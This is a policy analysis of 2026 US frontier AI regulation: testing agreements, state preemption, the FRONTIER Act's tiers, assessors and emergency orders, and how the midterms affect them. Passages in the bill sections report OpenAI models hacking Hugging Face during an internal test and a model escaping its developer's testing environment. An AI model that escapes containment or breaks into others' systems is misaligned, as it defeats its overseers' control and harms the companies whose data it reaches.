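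Pascal's objection concerns the accord's main weakness. The accord's steps may catch mistakes that a company would want to fix anyway, such as a badly isolated test environment. They do little to help a board that learns of a serious problem a week before a rival's launch, because the rival has not promised to wait. Public opinion provides some of the missing pressure. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good.

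### A shared floor or a seal of approval

On a hopeful reading, the testing agreements set a minimum standard for all the leading companies. Each accepts roughly the same tests and the same delay, so none loses customers by being careful. A skeptic could argue that the companies keep racing as before, and that the government's involvement reassures customers and legislators who might otherwise have demanded more.

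Both readings fit the bare fact that companies have signed, since signing is cheap either way. They lead to different expectations about what happens next:

| What to watch | Shared floor | Seal of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time when a rival is about to launch | About the same as usual | Shorter than usual |
| Matching clauses in company policies | Companies drop them or make them stricter | Companies keep them or add more |
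| Launches after a serious finding | Some slip | Almost none slip, and companies still mention the testing |
| Lobbying | Companies ask to make the tests binding on everyone | Companies cite the tests as a reason to avoid other rules |
| Companies that join late | They accept the same terms | They get easier terms |

The evidence on company policies favors the skeptics. Anthropic had had a testing agreement for about 18 months when it dropped its commitment to pause. If the agreement had let companies be cautious without falling behind, Anthropic should have found that commitment easier to keep. But Google, Microsoft and xAI had not yet joined, and a minimum standard doesn't work well when major competitors aren't held to it. A better test will be whether Anthropic restores the commitment now that they have joined.

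Lobbying offers mixed evidence on whether companies value the agreements mainly as protection from regulation. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept a federal agreement in place of the state's requirements, which is how a company would use a seal of approval. By September 2026, it was asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. It would have had little reason to do that if it mainly wanted protection from regulation, although it may have concluded that regulation was coming anyway.

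The most revealing evidence of whether competition is weakening cooperation would be testing time, because a race puts pressure on testing time first. Researchers would need to know when testers received each model, when it was released, and when the nearest competing model launched. They would also have to allow for differences between models, since a minor update needs less testing than a new system. Until the center publishes its access dates, outsiders can't tell whether companies are giving testers less time when competition is closest.

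On the terms that NIST has disclosed, the agreements do not yet set a floor. They require no minimum testing time, so a company that allows a month has no assurance that its rival won't allow two days. The June framework comes closer for hacking, since several rivals have accepted it and officials have shown that they may ask a company to wait. It could work as a floor if each company knew that the others would be treated the same way. But the government withdrew Anthropic's models after release, while it asked OpenAI to limit its model before release. A company that expects officials to treat its rivals more gently has less reason to be candid with those officials.

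## Deciding what to put into national law

A company can be sure its rivals face the same tests only if the law requires it. Congress considered several AI safety bills in 2026 and had passed none by early December. The bills differ on which developers to cover, whether outsiders must test a company's models, what officials may order, and how large the penalties should be. They also differ on whether states could still require more of developers, which has been the most contentious issue.

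### The December 2025 order against state laws

President Trump first tried to remove state AI laws without new legislation. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

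Finally, the order asked White House advisers to recommend a statute preempting state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The proposed statute could not preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on the government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed statute, so the task force could still sue over a state law on an exempted subject.

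An order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Constitution places itself, treaties and federal laws above state law, and only Congress can pass a federal law. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law.

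One of the order's arguments is that some state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. This argument has been hard to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. Requiring a developer to publish a safety document interferes with other states much less than the pork ban does.

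The order has achieved little against frontier safety laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit in Colorado, but that case concerns algorithmic discrimination. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and is still in force, and Illinois enacted its own law the following July.

The White House has also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which its framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their general laws protecting children and consumers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a blunter version of this idea, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

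### The bills and their status

The most detailed proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). In June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In July they turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety duties for large developers; three-year preemption of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
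| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, outside audits, emergency orders; preemption on three subjects with no end date | Introduced 23 July and sent to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their models, and Homeland Security could order emergency action | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An emergency "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in the Senate in mid-September |
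| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Mandatory safety reviews | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Trahan's revisions | Stronger state laws would survive, and officials could order corrective action | Proposed in November |

LegiScan's tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act by September beyond its referral to the committees. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

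In September, two senators tried to use unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass the Senate without debate or a recorded vote if nobody objects. One of them, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, sought it for his AI Emergency Button Act and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, made the same request for his bill on 29 September, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports this from Warner's office. The objection shows that supporters of a bill need the Senate's leaders to schedule a vote, though it doesn't show how a full vote would have gone. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026)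 reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were already pressing the leaders to schedule a vote on another AI bill.

Although Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he was negotiating his own AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, while chairing the Senate Commerce Committee. On the day of the block, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that these talks had stalled too. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Earlier that month, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

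### Which developers the law covers

The state laws put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the June draft used the same figure. This threshold misses a company that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would catch most such companies by also counting spending. It has three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

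| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in the past three years | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
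| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in the past three years | Review by a licensed assessor at least every six months |

An official could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This is a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model trained with half the threshold amount would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

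The fines are far larger than California's. A developer that broke the disclosure rules could owe up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost the smallest company in the top tier about a fifth of its average annual revenue. For the smallest company in the middle tier, 50 days of maximum fines would equal three years' revenue, so courts would presumably impose much less.

The bill also covers models used only by a company's own staff. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment as a reason for the bill. A developer would have to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't have to tell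 the company its model had broken into. OpenAI has asked for a law requiring developers to notify those affected. Lehane said in September that affected parties should get prompt written notice if a model gets past their security without authorization and reads, alters or destroys protected information.

### Whether the government must test

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to give their models to government testers. Each developer assesses its own models, and an auditor then checks whether the company followed its safety framework. For the largest companies, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The US center doesn't appear in the bill, so its testing agreements would remain voluntary.

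OpenAI's plan, *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is stricter on this point and would make testing by the center compulsory before release. But the center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the plan, points out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on the center's capacity to finish tests on time. On its current budget, the center would probably miss many deadlines. Congress could pay for more testers by charging developers a fee, as the FRONTIER Act does to cover registration.

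The OpenAI plan and the FRONTIER Act both rely on private assessors, but that industry barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment might be faster and more independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. This order seems better, because a new assessor with only one or two clients would find it hard to give a client a bad report.

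The FRONTIER Act contains provisions meant to protect the assessors' independence. An assessor would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get the findings softened first. But the developer would choose the assessor, and people harmed in a disaster could sue the assessor only for willful misconduct.

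The standard that assessors would apply is also weak. Under the bill, a developer has done enough to reduce the risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion. It would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could remove the risk entirely, because the test only compares total benefits with total risk. Under a better standard, assessors would also check whether another precaution is worth its cost.

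If the assessor recommends a repair, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the repair. Trahan's November proposal to allow corrective orders would address this gap by letting officials require a fix without taking the model off the market.

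### What officials could order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds for deaths and damage match those in the state laws. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so arguably the risk only has to exist now, even if any disaster is years away.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
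2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, has to show the company the evidence, and bears the burden of proof.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it if new findings show that the danger remains.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

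Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with any necessary redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days.

These protections are much better than those Anthropic had in June, when it got a letter that gave no details of the danger. But no court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic's models did, could end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it. Congress could correct this by letting a judge review provisional orders within two weeks.

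The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over a restriction imposed in another way. This would limit the government's power to use export controls as a substitute, though the government could still justify those controls on other grounds, such as the risk of foreign military use that Lutnick's letter cited. The rule might also cover an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model. But a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House is unlikely to sue over a request it has agreed to.

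Other bills would give different officials the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Homeland Security Department, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Commerce Department knows the companies better than Homeland Security does, but it is also supposed to promote their exports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new official in charge of AI security and could overrule the official's advice, so the bill does little to keep politics out of these decisions.

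### A floor or a ceiling

States could set stricter rules than Congress under a federal floor, but not under a ceiling. The June draft would have imposed a ceiling for three years, displacing state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and said state attorneys general would still enforce the new national standards, Roll Call reported.

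Safety groups objected most to the draft's preemption of state law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption, as written, would make it do more harm than good. The draft's federal duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress would then have had to act again or leave regulation to the states.

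The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption but removed its end date. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill displaces state law only on the functions it takes over. This is a sensible principle, but the text doesn't follow it consistently:

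- **Timing.** Preemption would start when the bill became law, but federal safety frameworks and audits would not be due for at least another year. For that time, nobody might be able to enforce a duty to publish a framework. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready.
- **Smaller developers.** The ceiling would protect every AI developer from state duties in the three areas, including those too small for most of the federal duties.
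- **Existing laws.** The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that SB 53, which is already in force, isn't new. Developers would presumably reply that the word covers any obligation beyond the federal ones.
- **Bans on release.** The three areas don't clearly include a law like SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The bill could therefore stop a state from asking for a document but not from banning a product, though a court might infer that Congress meant to prevent both.

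States would keep some power under either version. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue under the federal law, but would have to wait if the US attorney general brought a case over the same violation. State enforcement helps when federal officials lack the staff to enforce the law, but it doesn't help a state that thinks the law is too weak.

The federal law on car emissions is a compromise between a floor and a ceiling. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. However, a president who dislikes California's rules can refuse permission, so an AI law on this model would need a fixed test for granting it.

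### One company under each design

Suppose it is 2029, Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, and all the Act's deadlines have gone by. A developer earns $900 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. It has trained a model above the computing threshold and signed a testing agreement with the US center, and it sells the model in Illinois.

Illinois law classes the company as large because its annual revenue is over $500 million, but the FRONTIER Act puts it in the lowest tier because it has spent less than $1 billion on AI. The table shows what the company would have to do if Congress changed the bill into a floor, and if Congress instead kept the ceiling and the courts applied it to existing state laws.

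| Duty | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Give government testers access | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | To federal and state officials | To federal officials |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, under Illinois law | No |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Yes, under Illinois law | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, under Illinois law | Probably, since this is outside the three areas |

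The ceiling removes two of the company's main safety duties, and neither a federal duty nor the testing agreement replaces them. If the company spent another $200 million on AI within the same three years, it would move up a tier, and federal law would require a framework and an audit from it.

Much less would change for a company the size of OpenAI. The federal law would require it to publish a framework, commission a yearly audit and submit to a licensed assessor twice a year, which is more than any of the three states requires. For the largest developers, a ceiling would mainly stop states from adding duties in those areas later, perhaps after an accident that Congress was slow to respond to.

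### What companies, states and critics want

OpenAI asked Congress on 9 September 2026 for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and not to be used to restrict open-weight models. He wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned rather than wait for a perfect bill. Until then, OpenAI would support state laws. It endorsed four California bills that day, including some it had previously declined to back. The bills covered independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

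Lehane didn't say whether a federal law should stop states from going further. He wrote that making laws more uniform "does not mean freezing requirements in place". That is consistent with a federal minimum that states can exceed, or with a maximum they can't exceed but that a federal agency updates regularly. OpenAI can therefore still support either kind of bill, and its response to Trahan's revisions would show which it prefers. Anthropic has asked Congress for a fair and transparent power to stop releases, which the FRONTIER Act would partly provide.

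Industry and labor groups also resisted the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House wants a national standard that imposes as little as possible on developers. A strict national standard would end the patchwork just as well, so a company or official who accepts only a light one must object to something besides the patchwork. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, supported uniform safety standards for that reason.

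State leaders have mostly objected to waiting for Congress, and less to national rules themselves. Congress could use the test that California and Illinois already apply when accepting federal standards, and let a federal duty replace a state one only when the federal duty is in force and at least as protective. That would give developers a single rule on most points without leaving a gap before the federal rules take effect.

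### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Bills still pending when the old Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so Trahan's November revisions are a better guide to the next House bill than the text they wrote together in July. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, but he can still block requests for unanimous consent.

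But Democrats can't pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill. A bill that kept every state law might therefore pass the House but not become law. In the most likely bargain, Republicans would get some preemption and Democrats would get stronger federal duties, such as mandatory government testing or corrective orders.

Democrats also have less reason to hurry than they did a year ago, because the New York and Illinois laws will take effect even if Congress does nothing. The people who want state laws replaced need a bill, so they will probably have to offer more for it than they did in 2026.

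The new majority can strengthen oversight without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena the August testing framework, the testing agreements, and the center's unpublished evaluations. The administration may resist, and a court fight over a subpoena can take years, but Congress could also make part of the center's budget conditional on handing over the documents.
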